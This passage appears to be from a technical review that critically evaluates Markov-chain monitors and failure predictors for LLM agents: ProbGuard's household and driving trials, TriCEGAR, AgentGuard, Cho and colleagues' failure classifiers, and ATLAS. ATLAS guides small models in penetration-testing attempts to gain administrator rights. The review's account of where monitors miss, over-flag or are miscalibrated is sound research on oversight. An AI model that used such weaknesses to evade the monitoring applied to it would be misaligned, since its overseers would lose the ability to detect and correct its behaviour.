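Fitting the model to some runs and scoring its predictions on others avoids these approximations, because a model with more memory than the data can support will predict new runs badly. On the SWE-agent data, Cho and colleagues' chain, which uses only the last activity, scored 1.07 bits per step (lower is better). A logistic regression that weighs the last seven activities instead of counting every combination scored 0.69. Earlier steps therefore help predict what a bug-fixing agent does next, beyond what the last activity shows.

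The benefit depends on the data and the method. On ATBench, which has 1,000 runs, the same regression improved the score only from 1.24 to 1.18 bits. A method that combines counts from up to five steps back scored 1.31, worse than the simple chain. Earlier steps that help predict the next step also may not help predict the outcome. When Cho and colleagues based some of their failure-prediction features on the last two activities instead of one, the average AUROC fell by 0.021.

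If the log contains several attempts at the same task, all of them should be on the same side of the split. Otherwise the test measures only how well the model predicts further attempts at tasks it has already seen.

### Comparing times to success

TraceToChain's other test compares the time that successful runs take with the time the chain predicts. The chain gives the proportion of successful runs that finish within each number of calls. For the code-fixing agent, this is the probability of success within that many calls divided by 0.6. The last column below shows the proportions to expect in a log from an agent that behaves according to the two-row table above:

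| Calls | Fitted chain | Log |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the two columns, here 0.12. With 60 successful runs, the test rejects the chain at the 5 per cent level only if the gap exceeds about 0.18. So the chain passes, although the order test decisively rejected it. It passes despite predicting that seven of the 60 runs succeed in two calls, which is impossible for this agent. The test would need at least about 130 successful runs to reject the chain with a gap of 0.12.

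The KS test also excludes failed runs. A chain could predict twice as many successes as the log contains and still pass if the timing of those successes matched the log.

### TraceToChain's experiments

TraceToChain accepts a chain only if the KS test gives a p-value above 0.05 and the AIC difference is positive. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* tries this rule on three kinds of artificial data:

| Source of the traces | Amount | KS test | Order test |
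|---|---|---|---|
| A first-order chain with five states | 30 corpora of 300 traces | Accepted all | Accepted all |
| A second-order chain | 15 corpora | Rejected none | Rejected all |
| Seven chains based on MAST, a study of failures in multi-agent systems | 500 traces from each | Accepted all | Accepted all |

The second row shows why the rule needs both tests, since two-step memory can leave the times to success almost unchanged, as it did in the code-fixing example. The violation in that row was very strong, with AIC differences between −1,540 and −1,310, so the experiment does not show how often the order test would miss a weaker one. In the third row, the software checks traces sampled from the same chains it is testing, which the paper describes as a check of internal consistency.

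A further experiment tests the whole procedure on runs that it did not use for fitting. For each of seven agent designs, including ReAct, the software generated 400 traces from a Markov chain and added noise to the features of each step. TraceToChain clustered the steps and fitted a chain using 200 of the traces. The probability of success within $d$ steps was then

$$R(d)=\sum_{t=0}^{d-1}\big(Q^t r\big)_{\text{start}}$$

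where $Q$ contains the probabilities of moving between unfinished states and $r$ contains the probability of moving from each of them to success. Each term is the probability of succeeding at exactly step $t+1$.

The paper compares this curve with the proportion of the other 200 traces that had succeeded by each step, up to step 50. The largest gap for any design was 0.053, and the median was 0.048. With 200 test traces, sampling error alone can produce gaps of up to about 0.10, so it could account for all of the gaps observed.

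All seven chains also passed the KS test, but this is weaker evidence of a good fit than it seems. Six of the p-values were 0.987 or higher, and the seventh was 0.776. If the test were exact and the chains correct, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. They are probably so high because times to success are whole numbers, so many runs tie, and ties make the KS test reject too rarely.

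Because every trace came from a true Markov chain, the experiment shows that TraceToChain can recover such a chain when one exists, but not that agents behave like one. The paper's success curves for SWE-bench, τ-bench and AgentBench also come from invented chains, with states such as `issue_read`, `edit_file` and `test_run`, rather than from the raw logs, which the paper does not test.

### Success rates that disagree

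Two of the paper's tables give incompatible figures for the same agent designs. One lists, for each state, the probability $s_i$ of moving directly to success and the probability $f_i$ of moving directly to failure. These put limits on the probability of eventual success. If $w_i$ is the probability that a run ends from state $i$, then

$$P(\text{success})=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{s_i}{s_i+f_i}$$

This is a weighted average, so it must lie between the smallest and largest of the fractions, whatever the probabilities of moving between unfinished states. For ReAct, the lowest is 0.034/(0.034 + 0.085), or 0.29, in the state "retry", and the highest is 0.076/(0.076 + 0.072), or 0.51, in "plan". The other table gives the probability of eventual success directly:

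| Agent design | Limits implied by the exit probabilities | Eventual success in the other table |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.29 to 0.51 | 0.058 |
| Reflexion | 0.55 to 0.82 | 0.070 |
| Toolformer | 0.56 to 0.69 | 0.450 |

The first table lists six states for ReAct, while the second refers to a chain with nine. The three missing states could explain the difference only if at least four fifths of all runs ended from them, nearly all in failure. This is because at least 29 per cent of the runs that end from the six listed states succeed, so for the overall figure to be 0.058, no more than a fifth of runs could end from those six.

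Smoothing does not explain this. The interval given for "plan" implies nearly 300 departures, about 20 of them successes, so adding 1 to each count changes little.

The two tables may describe different chains. The second uses the paper's own matrices, derived from published MAST summaries, whereas the first may come from chains fitted to generated traces. The timing also suggests that the chains differ. With the listed exit probabilities, more than half of ReAct runs would still be going after three steps, but the chain in the second table is within 0.01 of its final success probability by then. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Neither table's figure is a measured success rate for ReAct.

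### Repeated attempts at a task

Benchmarks often run an agent several times on each task. They report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If $R$ is the chain's probability of eventual success and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-R)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^k=R^k$$

For the refund agent with a success rate of 0.72, five attempts would all succeed with probability 0.19, and at least one would succeed with probability 0.998.

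As the easy and hard bugs showed, shared task difficulty breaks these formulas. Let $p$ be the success probability for a particular task, with average $R$ over all tasks. In symbols, the inequalities from *Measuring the Unmeasurable* are

$$\text{pass}^k=\mathbb{E}[p^k]\ge R^k,\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^k]\le1-(1-R)^k$$

For $k\ge2$, $p^k$ is convex in $p$, so by Jensen's inequality its average over tasks is at least its value at the average success probability. The same is true of $(1-p)^k$. The formulas are exact only if every task has the same success probability.

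Real tasks differ enough to make the formulas useless. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, describe two bugs in the web framework Django that one agent attempted ten times each. It fixed one bug nine times and the other once, an average of 0.5. For five attempts at one of these two bugs, chosen at random, the formulas compare with the agent's actual rates like this:

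| | Formula with R = 0.5 | Using each bug's own rate |
|---|---|---|
| All five succeed | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| At least one succeeds | 0.97 | 0.70 |

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined ten attempts by each of two models at each of 500 SWE-bench tasks. One model had both successes and failures on only 41 per cent of the tasks, and the other on 35 per cent. If every task had the same success probability, anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, at least 65 per cent would have mixed results. This suggests that the probability varies between tasks, so a team that needs pass^k should estimate it separately for each task and average the results.

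### Success from the middle of a run

A monitor uses the chain's predicted probability of success from the agent's current state, and this prediction needs a separate test. The analyst picks one moment in each held-out run, such as the first visit to a given state, and looks up the chain's prediction. The analyst then groups runs with similar predictions and checks whether the proportion that succeeded in each group matches the predicted probability. One moment per run is enough because all the moments in a run share one outcome.

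In the earlier example with the Edited and Passing states, the chain gave a 0.92 probability of success from Passing. For the 80 runs that reached Passing, it predicted about 73 successes, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Only 65 succeeded, more than three standard deviations below the prediction.

A failure predictor must be tested at a moment that a monitor could identify during the run. "A quarter of the way through" does not qualify, because the length of a run is unknown until it ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the failure predictor of Cho and colleagues and tested it on SWE-agent runs. Its AUROC was 0.63 a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 at a fixed turn with about the same amount of the run available. Choosing the moment as a fraction of the run reveals the run's final length, which by itself predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.61.

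AUROC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right, because it depends only on how the model ranks the runs. If a chain halved every success probability, its AUROC would stay the same, but a monitor with a fixed safety threshold would intervene far too often. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recommends scores that are best, on average, only when the predicted probability at each point in the run is the true one. In its experiments, adjusting the predicted probabilities barely changed the ranking measures, while these scores revealed large errors.

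The simplest score of this kind is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. For the 80 runs that reached Passing, the chain's prediction scores 0.163, while predicting the observed proportion of 0.81 would score 0.152. The difference is small because most of the score comes from the unpredictability of individual runs, so it helps to report the predicted and observed proportions as well.

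## What the models predicted when they were tried on agents

Only some of the published trials used data from language-model agents. ProbGuard's household test ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in a simulated home. ATLAS learned from a penetration-testing agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and AgentGuard's demonstration used the bug-fixing agent RepairAgent. Cho and colleagues used public recordings, mostly from language-model agents. ProbGuard's driving test, however, monitored software with no language model, and TriCEGAR's traces came from randomized file operations.

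### A household agent with a monitor

Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard on SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of household tasks in which an agent can do something dangerous, such as switch on a microwave with a fork inside. The agent alternated reasoning with actions, and its language model ran at temperature 0. For each task, they recorded 30 runs and learned a Markov chain from them. When the predicted probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, ProbGuard either stopped the run or added a warning to the prompt.

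The first two columns of figures below are the published results, and the other two follow from them.

| Monitor | Unsafe | Completed | Neither | Unsafe if as many runs had stopped at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | 0% | |
| Stop at 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 21.9% | 31.7% |
| Stop at 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 37.5% | 25.4% |
| Stop at 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 74.5% | 10.4% |
| Stop at 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 87.0% | 5.3% |
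| Warn at 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 38.2% | |

Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed runs add up to 100 per cent, so apparently every run either became unsafe or completed its task. With the strictest monitor, 87 per cent of runs did neither, presumably because ProbGuard stopped them. Judging from the percentages, each setting probably had about 192 runs. If so, the remaining 13 per cent under the strictest monitor were 25 runs, of which 20 completed their task and 5 became unsafe.

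With ProbGuard's warnings, the agent completed 47.74 per cent of its tasks, compared with 59.38 per cent without the monitor. The 2025 version of the paper describes this as maintaining up to 80.4 per cent task completion, which is the first rate as a share of the second.

Stopping runs makes an agent safer even if the monitor picks them at random. A monitor that stopped 87 per cent of runs at random, before they did any harm, would have cut the unsafe rate from 40.63 to 5.3 per cent. ProbGuard cut it to 2.60 per cent, so random stopping would have achieved 35 of the 38 percentage points of that reduction. At the other thresholds it would have achieved 78 to 85 per cent of the reduction. Most of the improvement therefore came from stopping so many runs. The chain did help to pick out the dangerous ones, since at thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 the unsafe rate was half what random stopping would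 have given.

A harder test would compare ProbGuard with a short handwritten list of dangerous situations. In Wang and Sun's fork example, the learned chain initially gives a 0.04 probability that the fork will end up in a running microwave, and 0.34 once the fork is inside. At a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard does nothing at the start and intervenes when the fork goes in. A one-line rule would do the same. Any fixed chain with a fixed threshold amounts to a list of abstract states in which to intervene, so the probabilities are useful only if they produce a better list than a person would.

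Warning the agent looks more useful than stopping it. At the same threshold of 0.9, the agent completed more than four times as many tasks with warnings, although it was also unsafe more than five times as often. But each warning names the safety rule, the current state and the risky move, so the agent may have behaved better only because the warnings reminded it of the rule. Three more groups of runs would test this: one with the rule in the prompt from the start, one with the same warnings given just as often but at random steps, and one with warnings triggered by a hand-written list.

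Wang and Sun report none of these groups. They compare ProbGuard with AgentSpec, an earlier system of theirs that checks each action against hand-written rules, and find that ProbGuard used 12.05 per cent fewer tokens on average. They give no unsafe or completion rate for AgentSpec, so the comparison doesn't show which system makes the agent safer.

With stored answers, the monitor took less than 50 milliseconds per check, even for the largest chain. That is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes.

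### Warning times and false alarms in driving

The driving test used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic. Wang and Sun chose seven simulated scenarios in which the car breaks a traffic law or crashes, and learned a Markov chain for each from 30 traces. For each violation, they measured how many seconds earlier the estimated probability of staying safe had first fallen below the threshold. They also ran ProbGuard on safe drives to count false alarms.

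For comparison, they used REDriver, a monitor that measures how close the car's current speed, distances and other signals are to breaking the rule. The last column gives REDriver's results at the setting that gave the longest warnings.

| Scenario | ProbGuard at 0.3 | ProbGuard at 0.5 | ProbGuard at 0.7 | REDriver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
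| 2. Red light | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 3.30 s |
| 3. Collision | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s | 0.77 s |
| 4. Red light | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s | 3.53 s |
| 5. Red light | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s | 8.04 s |
| 6. Collision | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s | 1.71 s |
| 7. Traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| False alarms on safe drives | 0% | 75% | 100% | not reported |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from the threshold at which ProbGuard also flagged every safe drive. Its 100 per cent detection rate at that threshold is uninformative, because a monitor that always raises the alarm detects everything. The 2025 version of the paper reports warnings "0.77 to 38.66 seconds ahead", which is the range in the 0.7 column.

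The results at 0.3 are the ones a driver could use. In those results, four of the seven scenarios had more than six seconds of warning, and the other three had less than one. The average in scenario 4 was 0.01 seconds. Apollo's control cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, so if ProbGuard's warnings come in whole cycles, at most one run in ten could have had any warning. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and Sun's statement that every warning came strictly before the violation.

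Each check took 101 milliseconds on average, about as long as a control cycle, so the paper suggests checking once every ten cycles. At that rate, about once a second, a monitor would often check too late to give a warning of 0.34 or 0.77 seconds.

ProbGuard raised no false alarms at only one setting. At that setting, it warned earlier than REDriver in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. We can't tell from this which monitor is better without REDriver's false-alarm rate. ProbGuard's true false-alarm rate at that setting is also uncertain. The safe drives came from six scenarios, including pedestrian crossings and lane changes, but Wang and Sun don't say how many drives there were. If there were 30, the true rate could be as high as 9.5 per cent.

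### Whether the probabilities are right

A monitor's probabilities are calibrated if events that it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Wang and Sun call ProbGuard's explanations "well-calibrated". Their example is a difficult left turn, where the chain gives a slow car a 47.15 per cent risk of collision with nobody in the way and 56.78 per cent with another vehicle ahead that has priority. The second figure is higher, as it should be, but the current version of the paper doesn't compare either figure with how often the car crashed from that state. The main results of the 2025 version are violation rates, completion rates and warning times.

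The false alarms allow a rough check of ProbGuard's predictions. At a threshold of 0.7, it raises the alarm when it predicts a violation with a probability above 30 per cent. If its predictions were right, more than 30 per cent of the drives it flagged would end in a violation. In these six scenarios it flagged every safe drive, and a drive with a violation always triggers the alarm eventually, so it would flag every drive. Apollo would therefore have to break the rule or crash in more than 30 per cent of the drives. At a threshold of 0.5, the same reasoning gives a violation rate above 43 per cent. These rates are possible in stress tests but seem high for ordinary lane changes. The paper doesn't give the actual rate in the six scenarios, which would show whether the chain exaggerates the danger.

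In the household tests, ProbGuard with a threshold of 0.3 stopped a run only when the predicted probability of a violation exceeded 70 per cent. Compared with no monitor, the unsafe rate fell by 11.5 percentage points and the completion rate by 10.4, so only about half of the stopped runs would have become unsafe. With about 42 stopped runs, the gap between half and 70 per cent could be due to chance. A team could find out whether the predictions are too high by comparing them with outcomes on runs in which the monitor doesn't intervene.

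### Randomized file operations and RepairAgent

The TriCEGAR trial tested whether the model can recognise unusual runs. Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 baseline traces by reading and writing files at random, varying the length of the traces and the proportion of reads to writes. The anomalies in the 1,000 test traces included extreme lengths, unbalanced reads and writes, and malformed file paths.

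The detector multiplies the learned probabilities of all the moves in a run:

$$L=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_n$$

Here $p_k$ is the learned probability that the tool the agent called at step $k$ leads from the state before the call to the state after it. The detector treats a run as anomalous if the logarithm of the product of the $p_k$ is far below the average for past runs. The product shrinks as a run gets longer, so the detector compares a run in progress only with past runs at the same number of steps, for example after 10, 20 and 30 calls.

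Koohestani and colleagues give no rates for the anomalies TriCEGAR detected or for its many false alarms about the proportion of reads to writes. They suggest that the false alarms may come from abstract states that are too general. Another problem is that the formula includes the probability of each tool's result but not the probability that the agent chooses that tool. If an agent reads fifty files and writes none, its choices are unusual, but the formula doesn't reflect this when every read has its usual result. The imbalance can be detected only indirectly, when it takes the agent into a rare state. TriCEGAR also doesn't smooth its counts, so a single harmless transition that never occurred in the baseline makes the whole product of probabilities zero.

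The trial did not test the probabilities that TriCEGAR obtains from Storm, for example by comparing its maximum probability of success with a measured success rate. Even that comparison would have revealed little about how a language model works through a task, because the trial used random file operations.

Koohestani demonstrated AgentGuard on RepairAgent, a language-model agent, but reports no predicted probability of a successful repair, no number of repaired bugs to compare it with, and no measurement of how much computing AgentGuard used. The demonstration shows that AgentGuard's parts work together, but not how accurate its predictions are.

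### Using one agent's chain to guide another

For ATLAS, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues ran their penetration-testing agent 20 times on each of 12 vulnerable machines and learned a chain for each machine to summarise its runs. On one machine, an ordinary user can run any command as administrator. According to its chain, after discovering this the agent took control at once in 30 per cent of cases and explored further in the rest. If each of the 20 runs reached this point once, 30 per cent is six runs, and the 95 per cent interval is 12 to 54 per cent. The team did not check such figures on new runs and left model checking of the chains to future work.

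Their experiment asks whether a chain learned from a strong model's runs can help a weaker model. They used two small models from the Ministral family, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and gave each one five attempts at every machine. The table shows how many of the 60 attempts gained administrator rights:

| Help from the chain | 8-billion model | 14-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 (5.0%) | 1 (1.7%) |
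| The most common successful path | 1 (1.7%) | 7 (11.7%) |
| A strategy of two or three steps | 5 (8.3%) | 7 (11.7%) |
| A longer written guide | 5 (8.3%) | 13 (21.7%) |
| One suggestion at a time | 17 (28.3%) | 23 (38.3%) |

A program computed the common path from the chain, and a larger model wrote the strategy and the guide. During an attempt, ATLAS follows the chain to give one suggestion at a time. After each command, the small model assigns the result to a known category, and ATLAS moves to the matching state and suggests the next command. This works much better than instructions given in advance. With these suggestions, the larger of the two models tested succeeded on six of the 12 machines, compared with one without help. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues explain that small models lose track of where they are in a list of steps.

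The gain is large, but it's unclear how much of it came from the chain's probabilities. The suggestions include commands that worked for the stronger model on the same machine, and ATLAS also prevents repetition and detects dead ends. The small models without help had none of this. A better comparison would guide them in the same way using a single successful log, or using the same chain with all its probabilities made equal. The experiment also didn't test new machines, since every machine in it already had a chain.

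### Predicting the next step from recorded runs

Cho and colleagues have by far the most data from recorded agents. Their twelve public datasets cover coding, web browsing, desktop use, customer service and safety, and each contains between 184 and 8,337 runs. In their model, a Markov chain of activities, the state is the type of the most recent message or tool call. They fitted the model to four fifths of each dataset and tested it on the rest.

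To predict the next step, the chain picks the activity that most often followed the current one. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on four datasets. Agent Workflow Memory extracts typical sequences of steps from successful runs. The LSTM is a neural network that reads up to 50 earlier steps in order.

| Dataset | Most frequent activity | Chain | Agent Workflow Memory | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
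| SWE-agent (coding) | 49.1 | 65.7 | 26.6 | 85.0 |
| Customer service, airline | 30.8 | 69.2 | 55.9 | 79.6 |
| Customer service, retail | 27.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 80.7 |
| Customer service, telecom | 33.0 | 61.8 | 19.8 | 81.2 |

The chain clearly beats a guess that ignores the current state. It also beats Agent Workflow Memory, partly because the extracted workflows cover only some of the steps (57 per cent on SWE-agent). But the LSTM beats the chain by 8 to 19 percentage points. The next step therefore depends on a good deal besides the last activity, especially for the coding agent.

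A fifth result, from Cho and colleagues, is inconsistent with another figure they report. On SWE-smith, another coding dataset, they report that the chain predicted 100 per cent of 5,500 steps correctly and the LSTM 86 per cent. Elsewhere they give the remaining uncertainty about the next activity on this dataset as 0.63 bits. With nine possible activities, that much uncertainty means any predictor using only the last activity must be wrong on at least about 8 per cent of steps.

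They also gave GPT-4.1-mini the chain's probabilities in its prompt and asked it to predict the next step. On the retail dataset it was right 65.1 per cent of the time, compared with 52.9 per cent when it was given Agent Workflow Memory's sequences and 27.6 per cent when it was given neither. They chose the prompt format on this same dataset, but the chain's probabilities also gave better results on the other seven datasets they tried. The language model adds little, since the chain's own most likely step was right 72.6 per cent of the time on a larger sample of retail steps.

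### Predicting failure

The best-known result of Cho and colleagues is that they can predict which runs fail, with an AUROC of up to 0.94 on runs that they had held back. The results for the nine datasets with usable outcomes are:

| Dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Customer service, telecom | 0.941 |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 0.903 |
| ATBench (safety) | 0.894 |
| AgentNet (desktop) | 0.890 |
| Customer service, airline | 0.864 |
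| SWE-agent (coding) | 0.799 |
| Customer service, retail | 0.779 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith (coding, synthetic) | 0.703 |

These predictions are not probabilities of failure from a Markov chain. They come from a separate classifier that receives facts about each state in the run, such as how often the agent visited it, how long its messages were there and how often it met an error. The classifier also receives measures of how surprising the run was under the chain. For SWE-agent, other experiments in the paper show how much each kind of information contributes:

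| Information used for SWE-agent | AUROC |
|---|---|
| How surprising the run is under the chain | 0.452 |
| Whether a chain of successes or a chain of failures fits the run better | 0.626 |
| Length of the run | 0.659 |
| Reachability of risky states, in the manner of ProbGuard | 0.683 |
| Counts of activities and of pairs of activities, with summary statistics | 0.793 |
| Facts about each state, including message lengths and errors | 0.813 |

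The two scores that depend only on transition probabilities are the weakest. One is below chance, and the other predicts no better than run length. The best score is based on what happened in each state, but it is only 0.02 above a classifier that uses the sequence of activities and ignores message content and errors. That difference could be chance, because the test set contains about 63 successful runs.

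The fourth row comes from the closest thing to a test of ProbGuard on ordinary agent logs. Cho and colleagues rebuilt ProbGuard with activities as states, because nobody had written predicates for these datasets. They treated the activities most typical of failed runs as unsafe, then scored each run by its highest probability of reaching one of them within a given number of steps. Across five datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.72 and averaged 0.64, compared with an average of 0.82 for their own classifier.

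Even these modest figures overstate how well the rebuilt ProbGuard predicts failure. Cho and colleagues tried 20 settings on each dataset and reported the best, and they reversed the ranking whenever the AUROC fell below 0.5. A score with no information would come out above 0.5 under this procedure, so the 0.53 on SWE-smith is no evidence of predictive power. But the rebuilt ProbGuard was also at a disadvantage, because it had only activity names while their classifier had message lengths and errors. The comparison shows that a chain of activity names predicts failure poorly. A chain with predicates such as "the tests passed" might do much better, but Cho and colleagues didn't build one.

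### Stopping runs that will probably fail

Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that stops failing runs early, using two simple rules based on how much the agent loops and how many different states it has visited. On SWE-agent, the monitor stepped in after 32 per cent of the run on average and caught 95.5 per cent of the failures. Of the runs it flagged, 85.9 per cent failed. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of these two percentages, was 0.904.

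But 84.3 per cent of these runs fail, so a monitor that flags every run has an F1 score of 0.914, as Cho and colleagues point out. The rates imply that their monitor would also have stopped about 84 per cent of the successful runs. It was more selective on the airline dataset, where 76 per cent of the flagged runs failed, compared with about 60 per cent of all runs. On the retail dataset and SWE-smith, it did no better than flagging runs at random.

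The monitor was more useful under a stricter rule that flagged only the SWE-agent runs that went in circles most. It caught 11.3 per cent of the failures and stopped no successful run, but the test had only about 63 successful runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5 per cent. The alarm also came later, after 59 per cent of the run on average.

The customer-service data come from four language models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cho and colleagues found that one chain built from all four contains almost every move any of them makes. They conclude that the tools and tasks shape the agent's behaviour more than the model does. This holds for which moves occur, but a chain also depends on their probabilities. When they trained the failure predictor on one model's runs and applied it to another's, the average AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.79, and on the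 airline tasks from 0.93 to 0.77. Whether a run contains only known moves predicts its outcome about as well as chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50.

### The trials compared

| Data source | Model | Quantity checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini in a simulated home | ProbGuard, one chain per task | Unsafe and completed runs | Stopping at 0.9: unsafe 40.63% → 2.60%, completed 59.38% → 10.42%. Warning at 0.9: 14.07% and 47.74% |
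| Apollo driving software, no language model | ProbGuard, one chain per scenario | Warning time and false alarms | 0.01 to 15.84 s with no false alarms; up to 38.66 s with alarms on every safe drive |
| Randomized file operations | TriCEGAR, an MDP with learned states | Detection of planted anomalies | Detected anomalies, with many false alarms; no rates given |
| RepairAgent | AgentGuard, an MDP with hand-written states | None | Working demonstration |
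| DeepSeek V4 Flash attacking 12 machines | ATLAS, one chain per machine | Success of smaller models that follow the chain | 5.0% → 28.3% and 1.7% → 38.3% |
| Four public datasets, coding and customer service | Chain of activities | Next step | 62 to 73% correct; LSTM 80 to 85% |
| Nine public datasets | Classifier using facts about each state | Failure | AUROC 0.70 to 0.94 |
| Five of those datasets | ProbGuard rebuilt without predicates | Failure | AUROC 0.53 to 0.72, best of 20 settings |

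## Where varied tasks and open-ended behaviour break the model

ProbGuard's household trial and ATLAS used a separate chain for every task or machine. Each new bug is a new task for a code-fixing agent, so its team has to pool runs on many different bugs. A pooled chain can match every count in the log and still make badly wrong predictions about a run in progress.

### Easy and hard bugs in one chain

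In the four-state chain, 90 of the 100 logged runs reached B, the state where the agent has edited a file but not yet committed a passing fix. Suppose 50 of these runs were on easy bugs and 40 on hard ones. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the agent can succeed on any call from B, including the first.

| Runs reaching B | Stay in B | Success | Failure | Expected calls from B | Expected successes |
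|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 40 hard | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 200 | 10 |

Together these runs produce 210 stays, 60 successes and 30 failures, exactly the counts in the log. The fitted chain is therefore the same as before, and the overall success rate is still 60 per cent. But easy runs finish quickly, so the longer a run has been in B, the more likely it is to be a hard one:

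| Calls already spent in B | Easy runs left | Hard runs left | True chance of success | Chain's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 25 | 32 | 58% | 67% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 20.5 | 43% | 67% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 13.1 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 4.3 | 26% | 67% |

Every easy run eventually succeeds and a quarter of the hard ones do, so after $k$ unfinished calls the true chance is

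$$\frac{50\times0.5^k+\tfrac14\times40\times0.8^k}{50\times0.5^k+40\times0.8^k}$$

A monitor that stops runs when their estimated chance of success is below one half would never stop a run in B, even though the true chance is below one half after three calls.

An analyst can find this problem by grouping the calls from B by how long the run has been there. The chain gives every call a 0.20 chance of success, but in this log the proportion that succeed would fall from 0.30 on the first call to 0.16 on the fourth and 0.10 on the sixth. The chain also predicts that successful and failed runs both spend 3.3 calls in B on average, but here the successful runs spend 2.5 and the failed ones 5. TraceToChain's order test is less sensitive because it looks back only one call. $G^2$ would be about 8, compared with 54 in the earlier example, so the test could easily miss the problem in a smaller log.

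Real coding agents show the same difference in length. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Of these bugs, 29 were fixed by every agent, 416 by only some and 55 by none. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14 to 112 per cent, and every agent took more steps on harder bugs. But when the study compared runs on the same bug, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

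This reversal shows that much of the usual link between long runs and failure comes from the difficulty of the bugs. It doesn't show that an agent's chances improve as it keeps working on a bug. Each agent had only one run per bug, so the comparison is between different agents, and the stronger ones may work longer.

The simplest remedy is to learn a separate chain for each type of task. In the example, the probability of success from B would then be 1 for easy bugs and 0.25 for hard ones. The team could also adjust its forecast for a different mixture of bugs. If hard bugs made up two thirds of the runs reaching B, the success probability from B would fall to 0.5.

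It is hard to know a task's type when a run starts. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 bugs that no agent fixed, although the correct patch changed at most ten lines in one file and human annotators expected each to take less than an hour. They compared these with 25 bugs that had similarly small patches and that every agent fixed. Of 90 task features, only five differed between the two groups at the 5 per cent level, about as many as chance would produce. The strongest difference, in the number of failing tests that the fix had to make pass, is probably real, but a team doesn't have that number for a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

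Another remedy is to add a predicate that separates the runs as they progress, such as "at least three calls since the first edit". The chain would then give 43 per cent from the later state, which is right after three calls but ten percentage points too high after five. More thresholds would reduce the error but leave fewer observations per state.

### Hidden states

A hidden-state model keeps the easy and hard types without requiring anyone to label them. It estimates each type's probabilities and share from the log, then uses the run so far to work out how likely each type is. In the example, a run has a 56 per cent chance of being easy when it enters B. After three unfinished calls this falls to 23 per cent, and the predicted chance of success is $0.23\times1+0.77\times0.25$, or about 43 per cent, which is correct. But B now needs five free probabilities (two for each type and one for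 the share) instead of two. PRISM can represent the two types as two copies of B, but the monitor has to calculate the weights itself.

In a hidden Markov model, the hidden state can also change over time. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) used one in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* to study the related question of whether success on one task depends on how earlier tasks in the same conversation went. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of reading and coding questions without clearing the history. They chose the number of hidden states that best predicted the last 30 per cent of each series, stopping at three when a fourth added little.

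For Claude on reading and GPT-5.2 on coding, the chosen model had three hidden states, but it gave the held-out results only 1.2 to 1.3 times the probability that a model without hidden states did. In the other two series, the model without hidden states predicted better.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues mainly conclude that ignoring dependence makes reliability estimates overconfident, since their hidden-state model gave wider intervals. The evidence for this is weak. When they shuffled Claude's reading results completely, which should remove any dependence on order, the interval widened slightly, from 0.218 to 0.228. In simulated data with independent outcomes, the hidden-state model's interval was also more than five times as wide as the simpler model's. Much of the extra width therefore seems to come from fitting more states. The hidden-state model did predict much better in simulated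 data with strong dependence, so the method can work when outcomes are dependent. The researchers describe their experiment as a proof of concept. Their model does not apply directly to an agent's log, because its hidden state links successive tasks, not steps within one run.

Difficulty is only one of the things that B can hide. Another is whether the edits already made are any good. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, measured this by starting agents from work that another agent had submitted as complete, although it failed hidden tests. The agents received the original request and no warning that the work was wrong. Here are their success rates on tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks:

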